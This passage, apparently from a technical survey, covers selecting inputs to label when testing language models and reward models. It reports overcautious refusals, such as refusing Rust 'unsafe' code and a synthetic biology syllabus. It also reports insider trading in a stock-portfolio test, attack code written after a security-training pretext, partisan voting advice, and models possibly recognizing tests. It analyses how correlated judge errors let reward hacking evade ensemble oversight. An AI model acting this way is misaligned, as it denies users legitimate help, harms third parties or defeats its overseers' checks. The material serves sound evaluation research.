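| Five members, all at 0.01, and the response is harmful | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

Uncertainty sampling on the average prediction would rate the input where five members all predict 0.5 and the input where six members are divided as equally good choices to label. BALD scores the first input zero, because every member already predicts an even split among annotators and a label would not favor any member over the others. It gives the second a high score because the members are confident and cannot all be right. BALD also gives a score of zero to the input where five members all predict 0.01, even though they are all badly wrong.

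### Committees of reward models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a committee of reward models to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People compared video clips one to two seconds long, and each reward model learned from a different random sample of the comparisons. The algorithm generated many new pairs of clips and sent people the pairs on which the reward models' predictions had the highest variance. The paper calls this selection method a crude approximation and reports that it made performance worse on some tasks.

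Five years later, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried the method on text. Their pool held 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the one with the highest score, up to 4,096 labels. Scoring comparisons by variance or by the reward model's own uncertainty did not do significantly better than random selection.

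To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as an oracle, a stand-in for the truth. The rank correlation between the variance of the committee's predictions and their error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike, since all started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in their final layer and in which comparisons they learned from. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but it may also make the members' disagreement less useful.

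*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) reports better results from a method that sends only some prompts out for labeling. In each round, the target model writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small reward models, which share most of their computation, scores the responses, and each member votes for the one it scores highest. An oracle labels a pair of responses if the vote entropy is high, and the ensemble labels a pair itself if the entropy is low. The algorithm sets a new cutoff for every batch and drops pairs on which the members are individually close to 50–50, since those are probably ambiguous.

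The table compares AERO with online DPO, which sends every prompt to the oracle, and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble. The percentages are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests, corrected for response length. The number of oracle labels is in brackets.

| Target model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
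| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

Part of the saving comes from letting the ensemble label many prompts, so the most informative comparison is with random routing. On the smaller Llama model, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random. AERO had a higher average win rate than random routing at every label budget they compared, and did better overall in all three pairs of runs. But the gains may not carry over to harder requests. On Arena-Hard, with scores corrected for style, the trained 8B model scored 17.2% and the untrained one 17.0%.

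AERO also takes more computation than online DPO. Over three runs of the smaller Llama model, it saved 110,200 oracle labels but used about 93 more GPU-hours. At 8.3 cents per label, the crowdworker rate in the TikTok study, those labels would cost about $9,100. At a tenth of a cent per AI label, they would cost about $110, and the extra computing could cancel out the saving.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and steering through a maze, with a limit of 60 comparisons. When a program generated the labels, choosing comparisons by the BALD formula clearly helped an ordinary ensemble of five networks but made little difference to the method the paper proposes. When comparisons were chosen by variance instead, the two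 most accurate methods did no better than with random selection.

Zhou and Biyik also ran the test with preference labels from crowdworkers. None of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the crowdworkers' choices well. They attribute this to differing preferences among the crowdworkers, which a single reward model of this kind cannot represent.

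These results seem to depend on who supplied the labels. Active selection brought no benefit when humans judged summaries or simulated robots. AERO's gains came with labels from a reward model, which always returns the same label for the same input. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that human labels are the cause, but the BALD formula shows why they might be. A committee split between 0.05 and 0.95 scores 0.71 bits, but those predictions assume that annotators are nearly unanimous one way or the other. If annotators usually split 70–30, a well-trained committee would be divided between 0.3 and 0.7, and a label would be worth only 0.12 bits.

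### Finding a reward model's mistakes

A committee can also help find errors in the reward model itself. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* with a committee of five preference models, each trained on a separate set of prompts so that the models would differ. They then compared the committee's average prediction with an AI oracle's verdict on 37,614 new comparisons.

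Among the 10% of comparisons with the highest variance, the committee was wrong 40.6% of the time, against 24.3% overall. That is a lift of 1.7, while a perfect selection rule would have reached 4.1. Variance separated errors from correct predictions with an AUC of 0.67, which is better than most of the entropy measures in the previous section but still moderate. Among the 10% of comparisons on which the members agreed most, the committee was still wrong 8% of the time.

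In AERO, the error rate was higher where the ensemble agreed. In a separate run, the oracle checked the 6,381 pairs that the ensemble labeled itself during training. For each of these prompts, most members favored the same response, and the algorithm picked the pair about which the ensemble was most confident. The oracle contradicted the ensemble on 23.6% of these pairs.

Formenti and colleagues also tried to create useful comparisons by training one language model to write responses on which the committee would agree and a second to write alternatives on which it would disagree. Before training, 4.4% of the comparisons had high variance and were wrong according to the oracle. Training raised this to 9.6%.

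The training probably made things worse for developers with a fixed label budget, though. About 44% of the high-variance comparisons were errors before training and about 30% after it, so labeling only those comparisons would have found more errors per label with the untrained models. The method saves on generating comparisons, but that usually costs less than labeling them.

### Twelve models on clashing principles

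A committee can also consist of complete language models, and the selection rule can compare how they behave. Zhang and colleagues used twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, they had language models write a request that made it hard to satisfy both values. Neutral requests seldom push a model to take a side, so they added versions in which the user clearly favors one of the values.

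One request asks whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. To measure such differences, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 write a scale of possible responses for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favors it), and then score all twelve responses on both scales. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one as the disagreement score.

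Disagreement counted as high when the standard deviation was at least 1.5, which means at least two models were 3 or more points apart. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests produced substantial differences across most of the models.

This score favors requests that split the models into opposing groups. If eleven models score 5 and one scores 0, the standard deviation is only 1.4, which is below the threshold. A failure in only one model can therefore go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures separately, by listing responses whose scores differed by at least 4 points from those of at least nine other models. Grok 4 had the most of these responses, including one that told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris.

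They then checked whether disagreement leads to failures. Three AI judges graded the responses of the five OpenAI models against the detailed rules that OpenAI publishes for its models. A response failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
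|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Choosing requests on which the five OpenAI models disagreed gave a lift of 3.4 for finding requests on which at least one model failed, and 4.6 for finding those on which all five failed. When Zhang and colleagues sorted these requests by disagreement score, the share on which all five failed rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

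When the models differ, at least one fails more often, which is unsurprising because five different responses give more chances for a failure than five similar ones. All five also fail together more often. This result is more interesting because varied responses should make it more likely that at least one is acceptable.

The percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42), and Claude Sonnet 4 marked 48.1% of responses as failures while o3 marked 35.5%. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail a response, all five models would have failed on 49.4% of the high-disagreement requests instead of 9.7%. The baseline requests were also designed to be difficult, so none of these figures estimates how often the models break the rules in ordinary use.

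### A faulty model or a faulty rule?

Some of the published examples support Zhang and colleagues' argument that the rules are often the cause when five varied responses all fail. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should assume that users have good intentions and should also avoid helping with dangerous activities. If a user asks for risky information with a legitimate research use, answering may break the safety rule, and refusing may break the rule about good intentions.

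The request about internet prices is less clear. One response emphasized fairness, another emphasized the market, and both failed for not being objective. Zhang and colleagues suggest that no truly neutral position may exist on such questions. But a response that set out both considerations and left the decision to the user might have passed. Five models' failure to find an acceptable response doesn't prove that there isn't one.

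If the judges pass at least one response to a request, the rules can be satisfied. Among requests with high disagreement between the OpenAI models, 77% had a mixture of passes and failures, while all five models failed on 5.1%. Sampling by disagreement therefore found far more apparent faults in particular models than in the rules, although some of these will be mistakes by the judges.

Several of the published examples are clearly model faults. Larger models refused a request for code that uses "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is a technical term, while smaller models correctly treated the request as harmless. Claude Opus 4 refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to an extra safety classifier.

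Disagreement among the judges is better evidence about the rules, because the judges all read the same response and the same rules. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. The judge o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements, but Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and found that most came from different readings of the rules, not from oversights.

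Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that gaps in the rules are the only cause of the differences, because the models also differ in pretraining data and training methods. Using Claude models to supply the values and score the responses may also have introduced a bias.

Disagreement sampling would have missed one of their examples because the models behaved alike. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges failed every refusal, since the rules require models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. But the rules also require factual accuracy, so it is debatable whether refusing was wrong.

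### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this limitation applies to every committee. Suppose $J$ judges score a response whose true quality is $q$, and judge $j$ makes an error $e_j$, so that its score is $r_j = q + e_j$. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean:

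$$D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j - \bar r)^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(e_j - \bar e)^2$$

The true quality cancels out, and so does any error that all the judges share.

No formula that uses only the judges' scores can separate a response's true quality from an error that all the judges share. Adding any amount $h$ to the true quality $q$ and subtracting it from every judge's error $e_j$ leaves each score unchanged, since $(q + h) + (e_j - h) = r_j$. This holds even if $h$ differs from one response to the next, and anything calculated from the scores stays the same too. If five judges all give a response 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all five judges may be 5 points too generous. Distinguishing the two requires information from outside the committee or an assumption about how the judges err.

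Afrin and Shihab also work out how much error disagreement misses. Write each judge's error as $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is the shared part and $u_j$ is the judge's own part, and assume that all the parts are independent. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}.$$

The table applies these formulas to five judges, each with an error variance of 1.

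| Share of each judge's error variance that is shared | Expected disagreement | Variance of the error in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 1 |
| 56% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last two columns always add up to 1, so among committees whose members are equally prone to error, the one that disagrees least has the least accurate average.

Shared errors also do more damage when a developer trains against the committee's average score. A response gains little by exploiting one judge's quirk, because the other judges' scores dilute the effect, but averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the judges make. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that generates $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. If extreme errors are rare enough, that score overstates the response's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ in expectation, where $v$ is the variance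 of the error in the average. For five judges and 32 responses, the limit is 1.2 points if the errors are separate and 2.6 if they are shared.

Disagreement can still be useful despite the proof. An unfamiliar input may increase both the judges' separate errors and their shared errors, and disagreement will then point toward both. This may partly explain why Formenti and colleagues found five times as many errors in the high-variance tenth as in the low-variance tenth. But developers cannot tell from the committee alone whether the two kinds of error increase together on their own data.

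### How often models fail together

Afrin and Shihab cite two 2025 papers that document correlated failures across large model families: *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, and *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues. Afrin and Shihab's own measurements also show correlated errors. Averaging four AI judges reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would have. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, the value in the middle row of the table above.

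The true correlation between the judges' errors could be lower. Afrin and Shihab had no perfect measure of quality, so they measured each judge's error against another AI model. When this reference model makes a mistake, all the judges appear to be wrong together. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in the reference model looks exactly like an error shared by the whole committee.

The OpenAI results also show that models tend to fail on the same requests. On high-disagreement requests, at least one of the five models failed 82.1% of the time. If the models had failed independently, all five would have failed on at most 0.2% of those requests. All five actually failed on 5.1%, about 24 times as many. The five models come from one company and presumably share much of their training, so a committee of models from different companies might do better. Some of the excess also comes from faults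 in the rules and errors by the judges.

A committee can miss failures even when the correlation between pairs of models is low. If three models each fail on half of all inputs, with no correlation between any two of them, all three could fail together on none of the inputs or on a quarter of them. To learn how often the whole committee fails at once, a developer has to count those cases directly.

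### More varied committees and outside checks

Choosing committee members that are less alike reduces the errors they share but doesn't eliminate them. According to Afrin and Shihab, a study by Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differ more usefully when they start from different pretrained models than when they differ only in fine-tuning. This fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion about why their committee failed. Eisenstein's study also found that some failures remained common to every member.

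The benefit can also be small. Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five judges on grade-school math problems, which have exact answers to check the judges' choices against. With 32 candidate solutions per problem, all five judges together picked a correct one 10% of the time. Averaged over several numbers of candidates, the five judges did 2.8 percentage points better than a single judge. More elaborate ways of weighting the judges did not clearly improve on a simple average. The model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right, so the gain might be larger with a stronger model.

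The other remedy is to check the committee against something that does not share its errors, such as an exact answer in mathematics. For open-ended requests, another AI model may be a poor substitute. Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, a response that one model rated highly tended to get a lower rating from the other.

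The remaining option is human labels, and some of them have to go to inputs on which the committee agrees. This can take few labels when shared errors are common. At the 23.6% error rate in AERO's audit, checking 100 such pairs would reveal about 24 mistakes, enough to show that agreement is not a reliable sign of accuracy. The check is much less useful for rare failures.

### Which groups a committee can reach

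In the invented pool, a committee should find much of group A, the 900 failures where the target model is uncertain, because comparable models will often disagree on those inputs.

Whether disagreement sampling finds the failures in group B depends on which models are on the committee. All 50 failures are in one rare topic, which a model from another company may have learned well. Copies of the target model trained from the same starting point may all have the same gap. Suppose a committee of models from several companies disagrees on 4,000 prompts, including 600 of the failures in group A and 40 of those in group B. Labeling 500 of these prompts at random would find about 75 failures from group A and 5 from group B. Uncertainty sampling found about 90 failures but none from group B, so the committee's result is better for a developer looking for blind spots, even though it includes fewer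 failures in total.

Those numbers depend on a very good committee. If disagreement separates failures from successes with an AUC of 0.67, as in the tests by Formenti and colleagues, the calculation used earlier for entropy gives about 15 failures from 500 labels, compared with 5 from random selection.

A committee that votes on whether each response is acceptable will miss group C, because all comparable models also fail on its 50 prompts and the vote will be unanimous and wrong. Randomly checking the 96,000 prompts on which the committee agrees would help very little, since it would find one group C failure for every 1,920 labels. Disagreement could still reveal some of these failures if the models fail in different ways and the score compares the content of their responses, as the 0-to-6 scale does. If the models all give the same bad answer, no committee of these models will select the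 prompt.

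## Coverage: spreading labels over the space of inputs

Uncertainty and disagreement sampling both use models' predictions to choose which inputs to label. Coverage methods ignore those predictions and spread the labels out so that no large region of the input space goes unchecked. They are an obvious candidate for finding failures on rare topics, where a model may be wrong without being uncertain.

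How well a sample covers the inputs depends on how the developers describe those inputs. One measure uses the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from the prompts so that similar texts get similar values. A sample has good coverage by this measure if every prompt in the pool is close to a labeled one. Developers can also sort the prompts into topics and count the share of topics with at least one label. If they have written rules for the model's behavior, they can count the share of rules that at least one test addresses. These measures can disagree, since 500 prompts from 200 topics might all test the same rule.

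### Greedy k-center selection

The standard distance method tries to minimize the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any prompt to its nearest labeled prompt. Choosing the best set of $k$ prompts is called the k-center problem, and no known algorithm solves it quickly for every large pool. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) therefore starts from a greedy method that repeatedly labels the input farthest from its nearest labeled input.

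Suppose seven prompts lie on a line, the one at position 1 already has a label, and the developers can pay for two more.

| Position of prompt | Distance to nearest label at the start | After labeling 20 | After labeling 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 20 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The final radius is 2, because the prompt at 6 is 2 away from the label at 8. Labeling 7 instead of 8 would have given a radius of 1. The greedy radius is never more than twice the best possible one, and in this example it is exactly twice. In their study of clashing principles, Zhang and colleagues used a version of k-center selection that also gave more weight to requests on which the models disagreed.

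Sener and Savarese prove that, under certain assumptions, the average loss on the whole pool differs from the average loss on the labeled examples by at most

$$\delta\,(\lambda_\ell + \lambda_\eta L C) + \sqrt{\frac{L^2\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Here $\delta$ is the covering radius, $n$ is the size of the pool, $C$ is the number of classes and $L$ is the largest possible loss. The two constants $\lambda_\ell$ and $\lambda_\eta$ limit how quickly the model's loss and the probabilities of the labels can change with distance. The theorem therefore assumes that nearby inputs behave alike. It also assumes that the model makes no errors on the labeled examples. In experiments on three image classification tasks, the method trained more accurate models than random selection and several kinds of uncertainty sampling did.

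Later results were less favorable. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) reports that k-center selection gave a larger error than random selection on some datasets. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, questions whether the theorem explains the method's successes. If every input has one correct label, the original bound is informative only when the radius is smaller than the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels, divided by the number of classes. At such a radius, copying the label of the nearest labeled example would already classify the whole pool correctly. In Equilbey's experiments, a smaller radius did not consistently go with a smaller gap in loss. On two pools of images, reducing the average distance to the nearest labeled example, instead of the largest distance, gave better accuracy than random selection.

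One weakness of the largest distance is that a few outliers can determine it. In the example, the first label went to the isolated prompt at 20. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, instead fix a radius and choose labels that bring as many inputs as possible within it. They prove a bound for a classifier that copies the nearest label:

$$\text{error} \le (1 - \text{coverage}) + (1 - \text{purity})$$

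Coverage is the share of inputs within the radius of a labeled input, and purity is the share of inputs whose neighbors within the radius all have the same label as the input itself. A larger radius raises coverage but lowers purity. With a radius of 1 and one label available, this method would pick the prompt at 7, which covers three prompts, and leave the one at 20 for later. The method clearly beat k-center selection on image recognition when labels were very scarce.

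All these experiments measured the accuracy of a trained classifier. In a search for blind spots, the prompt at 20 may be the better choice because nobody has yet checked anything like it, even though learning about it hardly changes average accuracy. However, it may also be garbled text that no user would ever send.

### Scoring how spread out a sample is

Topic entropy applies the entropy formula to the share of the sample in each topic, then divides by the highest possible value:

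$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t}{\log_2 |T|}$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the sample in topic $t$ and $|T|$ is the number of topics. If eight prompts fall evenly into four topics, the score is 100%. If one topic has five prompts and each of the other three has one, the score is 77%.

The log-determinant score works on embeddings. For $n$ prompts with embeddings of length 1, it is

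$$D = \frac{1}{n}\log\det(K + \epsilon I),$$

where $K$ holds the similarity of every pair of prompts and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes it as a measure of the volume that the embeddings span. With two prompts of similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$ (ignoring $\epsilon$). It is 1 for unrelated prompts, 0.64 at a similarity of 0.6 and only 0.02 at 0.99, so the score penalizes near-duplicates heavily.

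Huang and colleagues used both scores when they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on general-knowledge questions that take several steps of reasoning. They rescaled the log-determinant score to run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the questions | Topic entropy | Log-determinant score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from a benchmark | 68.4% | 1.00 | 17.3% |
| Choice from the benchmark by a surrogate | 71.9% | 0.71 | 48.0% |
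| A language model, without guidance | 99.3% | 0.57 | 30.3% |
| A language model, given random examples | 99.5% | 0.98 | 22.3% |

A set of questions can score high on one measure and low on the other. Questions from the unguided language model spread very evenly over topics but resembled each other in wording or structure, while random benchmark questions were less alike but spread less evenly. Neither score predicted the failure rate. On math problems, the questions that a language model wrote from random examples scored close to the maximum on both measures, but the target model failed only 6.3% of them, compared with 30.0% of the less varied questions that the surrogate chose. The next section covers how Huang and colleagues combine failure prediction with a search across topics.

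Topic entropy is also a poor way to detect a missing topic. A sample with labels spread evenly over 199 of 200 topics still has 99.9% of the maximum entropy.

### Adding spread to uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling tends to pick near-duplicates because developers collect labels in batches. The selection rule scores each input separately, so a reworded copy of a high-scoring prompt gets almost the same score. Labeling one of them would make the model less uncertain about the other, but the scores don't change until the developers retrain the model.

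Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, using the same comparisons of Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving had used. The pool contained about 14,000 distinct posts, most with several pairs of summaries. When the BALD formula chose the batches, only about 70% of the posts in each batch were distinct.

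Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for spread. It picks the comparison with the highest value of

$$\text{BALD} + \beta\Big(\log D(x) - \frac{\psi(n(x)+1)}{d}\Big).$$

$D(x)$ grows with the distance from prompt $x$ to its near neighbors in the pool, $n(x)$ is the number of those neighbors already in this batch or an earlier one, and $d is the number of dimensions of the embedding. The function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the whole term. A prompt therefore scores higher if it lies in a sparse region and lower if its neighbors have labels. The algorithm updates $n(x)$ after each pick without retraining anything, so the score of a near-copy of the last pick drops immediately. Nearly all of BAL-PM's batches contained only distinct posts until few new ones remained.

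BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to train an equally good preference model for Reddit posts. On news articles, which differed from the training data, it needed about 68% fewer. The saving on Reddit posts was almost the same (31% to 32%) when Melo and colleagues used embeddings from models with 70 and 140 billion parameters. BALD alone did not help on Reddit posts, as Gleave and Irving had found.

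These label savings make the improvement in the preference model sound larger than it is. On the Reddit posts, the average loss stayed roughly between 0.61 and 0.63 for most of the experiment, while guessing would give 0.69. When learning is this slow, a very small improvement can take thousands of labels. Melo and colleagues did not test whether using these preference models in training produced better language models. They warn that the spread term could favor nonsensical prompts if these are scattered around the embedding space.

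### Auditing a model rule by rule

An auditor can split a developer's published rules, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec, into separate statements and write tests for each one.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this for 16 models and three documents: 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google. A language model wrote 20 prompts for each statement, and other language models judged the responses. When each company's model was the judge, compliance averaged about 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from weak to strong tests of each statement, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models comply in ordinary use.

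*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an audit from early 2026, divided the documents more finely, splitting Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. For each rule, an auditing agent called Petri wrote a scenario and pressured the target model in a conversation of up to 30 turns, often with simulated tools such as email or a database. An AI judge scored every transcript on 38 scales, and Claude models then checked the worrying ones against the written rules. Most models had about one transcript per rule. The table gives the share of transcripts with a confirmed violation.

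| Target model | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4% | 6.1% |

Both companies' newer models followed their own developer's rules much better than the older ones did. The improvement is too large to be chance, although the 95% interval for 4 violations in 205 transcripts runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The audit does not show how much of the improvement came from training on the documents, from better training in general, or from models recognizing that they were being tested. Some of the higher violation rates on the other company's document reflect real differences between the rules. For example, Claude told users about confidential instructions that OpenAI's rules would require it to keep private.

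An audit like this guarantees that somebody has at least tried to test every rule, which a random sample of user prompts would not. But one conversation is a weak test of a rule. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of the relevant conversations, a single test will miss it 90% of the time, while 20 independent tests will all miss it only 12% of the time.

The audit also ran a second search, using single prompts instead of long conversations, and found violations that Petri had missed. To save money, this search grouped the rules by section and pursued whichever violations were easiest to trigger. It confirmed 106 violations by Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with Petri's four, but largely gave up on covering the rules evenly. As a result, 72% of the 106 were invented facts or figures.

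Testing rules one at a time can also miss conflicts between them. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but it should also follow most instructions from the businesses that deploy it. Four of the seven violations by Claude Opus 4.6 occurred when a business had told it to pose as a human. Petri happened to find this conflict, but 205 rules form 20,910 pairs, and an audit with one conversation per rule can't test them all.

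The percentage of rules covered depends on how the auditor divides the document. Ahmed and colleagues extracted 46 statements from OpenAI's document, while the later audit extracted 197 rules from what may have been a newer version. One prompt about medical advice could cover a whole statement in the shorter list but only a small part of the same content in the longer one.

Bad wording can also make a test misleading. An OpenAI statement on preventing imminent harm told models to give only generic advice and to acknowledge their lack of training. When models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the judges marked them as non-compliant, even though CPR could have saved the person's life. A list of rules also gives an auditor no direct way to look for misbehavior that its authors never thought to forbid.

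### Do nearby inputs behave alike?

If a model responds similarly to similar prompts, one label can cover them all. A test with 36 rewordings of one scenario shows that this assumption can fail badly. In the scenario, a model manages a struggling company's stock portfolio, and a colleague passes on a tip about a secret merger. The rewordings changed names, punctuation, sentence structure or the whole text, but kept the dilemma. Testers ran each version 300 times on seven models.

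Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B always refused to trade on the tip. The other four models' behavior depended heavily on wording. Llama-3.3-70B broke the law in 43% of runs when its employer was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Across all versions of the scenario, its highest and lowest rates were 88.7 percentage points apart. Repeating the original version six times produced much less variation, so randomness in the responses can't explain most of the difference.

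This is only one scenario, and the models that always refused may be just as inconsistent elsewhere. The audit of Anthropic's constitution found such a case in Claude Opus 4.5. The model refused to write code for attacking industrial control systems when the user claimed to be a penetration tester, an academic, a government employee or a novelist, but wrote it when the user said it was for training security analysts.

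These results make Equilbey's condition hard to meet. Two prompts that differ only in a company name have almost identical embeddings, so if the model complies with one and refuses the other, the smallest distance between prompts with different outcomes is close to zero. The covering radius would have to be even smaller, which in practice means labeling almost every prompt.

A tester can try several wordings of each request instead of one. If a model fails on half of the possible wordings, a single test has a 50% chance of missing the problem, while five independent tests have about a 3% chance. The same budget then covers fewer requests, as it does when several people label each item.

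An older line of research measured coverage inside the model. In 2017, Pei and colleagues introduced a testing tool called DeepXplore, which meas​ures neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold. The measure is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a test suite runs. Researchers hoped that inputs activating new neurons would also reveal new faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this in 2020 by generating inputs that raised neuron coverage, and found that higher coverage went with fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. A likely reason is that the same neurons contribute to both good and bad behavior, so a test can activate a neuron without triggering any of the faults it contributes to.

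### The number of regions grows exponentially

Covering every combination of features quickly becomes impossible. If developers divide each of $d$ features into $m$ categories, they get $m^d$ cells. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 cells, and twenty give more than a million.

Suppose developers describe prompts by 200 topics, 20 languages, 5 types of user, 4 tones and 3 lengths. That makes 240,000 combinations, and 500 labels can cover at most 0.2% of them. Even covering every pair of topic and language would take 4,000 labels.

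Embeddings have the same problem. In a space with $d$ dimensions, halving the covering radius takes roughly $2^d$ times as many labels, or about 1,000 times as many when $d$ is 10. Embeddings often have thousands of dimensions. Real prompts fill only a small part of that space, which reduces the number of labels needed, but the radius still shrinks very slowly as the developers add labels.

Coverage is therefore practical only over a short list of categories, and somebody has to choose which ones matter.

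### Equal shares for 200 topics

The invented pool shows how a good choice of categories can help. A random sample of 500 puts an average of only 0.5 labels in the rare topic that contains group B, so it has a 0.78 probability of missing group B entirely.

If the developers instead divide the labels equally among the 200 topics, half of the topics get 2 labels each and the rest get 3. Half of the prompts in group B's topic are failures, so the chance of finding none of them is about 25% with two labels and about 12% with three. Overall, the chance of missing group B falls to about 18%.

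The total number of failures found is hardly higher than with random selection. If groups A and C are spread evenly over the other topics, the developers would find about 4.5 failures from group A, 1.25 from group B and 0.25 from group C, or 6 in total. Random selection would find 5, and uncertainty sampling about 90. The chance of missing group C stays at about 0.78 because its failures have no topic in common.

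A mixed strategy does fairly well here. Using 250 labels on the least certain prompts and dividing the other 250 equally among the topics would find about 48 failures, with a 0.44 chance of missing group B.

How much spreading labels across topics helps find group B depends on the topic list. Suppose the developers had used 100 broader topics of 1,000 prompts each, with group B's failures inside one of them. Each topic would get 5 labels, but only 5% of the prompts in group B's topic would be failures. The chance of missing group B would be $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, almost the same as with random selection.

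## Predicting failures directly with a cheap surrogate model

Coverage methods don't use the labels that show which inputs caused failures. A surrogate model, which takes little compute to run, learns from these labels to predict where the target model will fail. It searches for inputs that resemble past failures rather than inputs on which the target model is uncertain.

The surrogate can therefore find some failures where the target model is confident. Suppose the target model confidently tells a user to clean a bathroom with bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner, and an annotator marks the response as unsafe. A request about cleaning a kitchen with bleach and vinegar is similar, so the surrogate ranks it highly, regardless of how confident the target model is. But the surrogate will rank a confident failure low if annotators haven't already found a similar one.

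### How past failures change the predictions

ProEval, the testing tool from Google DeepMind, uses a Gaussian process as its surrogate, a statistical model that gives each input a predicted score (1 means failure and 0 means success) and an uncertainty, and updates both after every verdict. The model needs a starting prediction for each input and a covariance for each pair of inputs, which determines how much a failure on one should change the prediction for the other.

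Huang and colleagues get these numbers in two ways. If other models have already answered the same questions, the starting prediction for each question is the share of those models that failed it, and the covariance between two questions measures whether the same models tend to fail both. Suppose two of five models fail question A, the same two fail question B, and a third model fails question C. The covariance is 0.3 between A and B and −0.1 between A and C, so if the target model fails A, the prediction rises for B and falls for C. If no model has answered the questions, the covariance comes from the similarity of the questions' embeddings.

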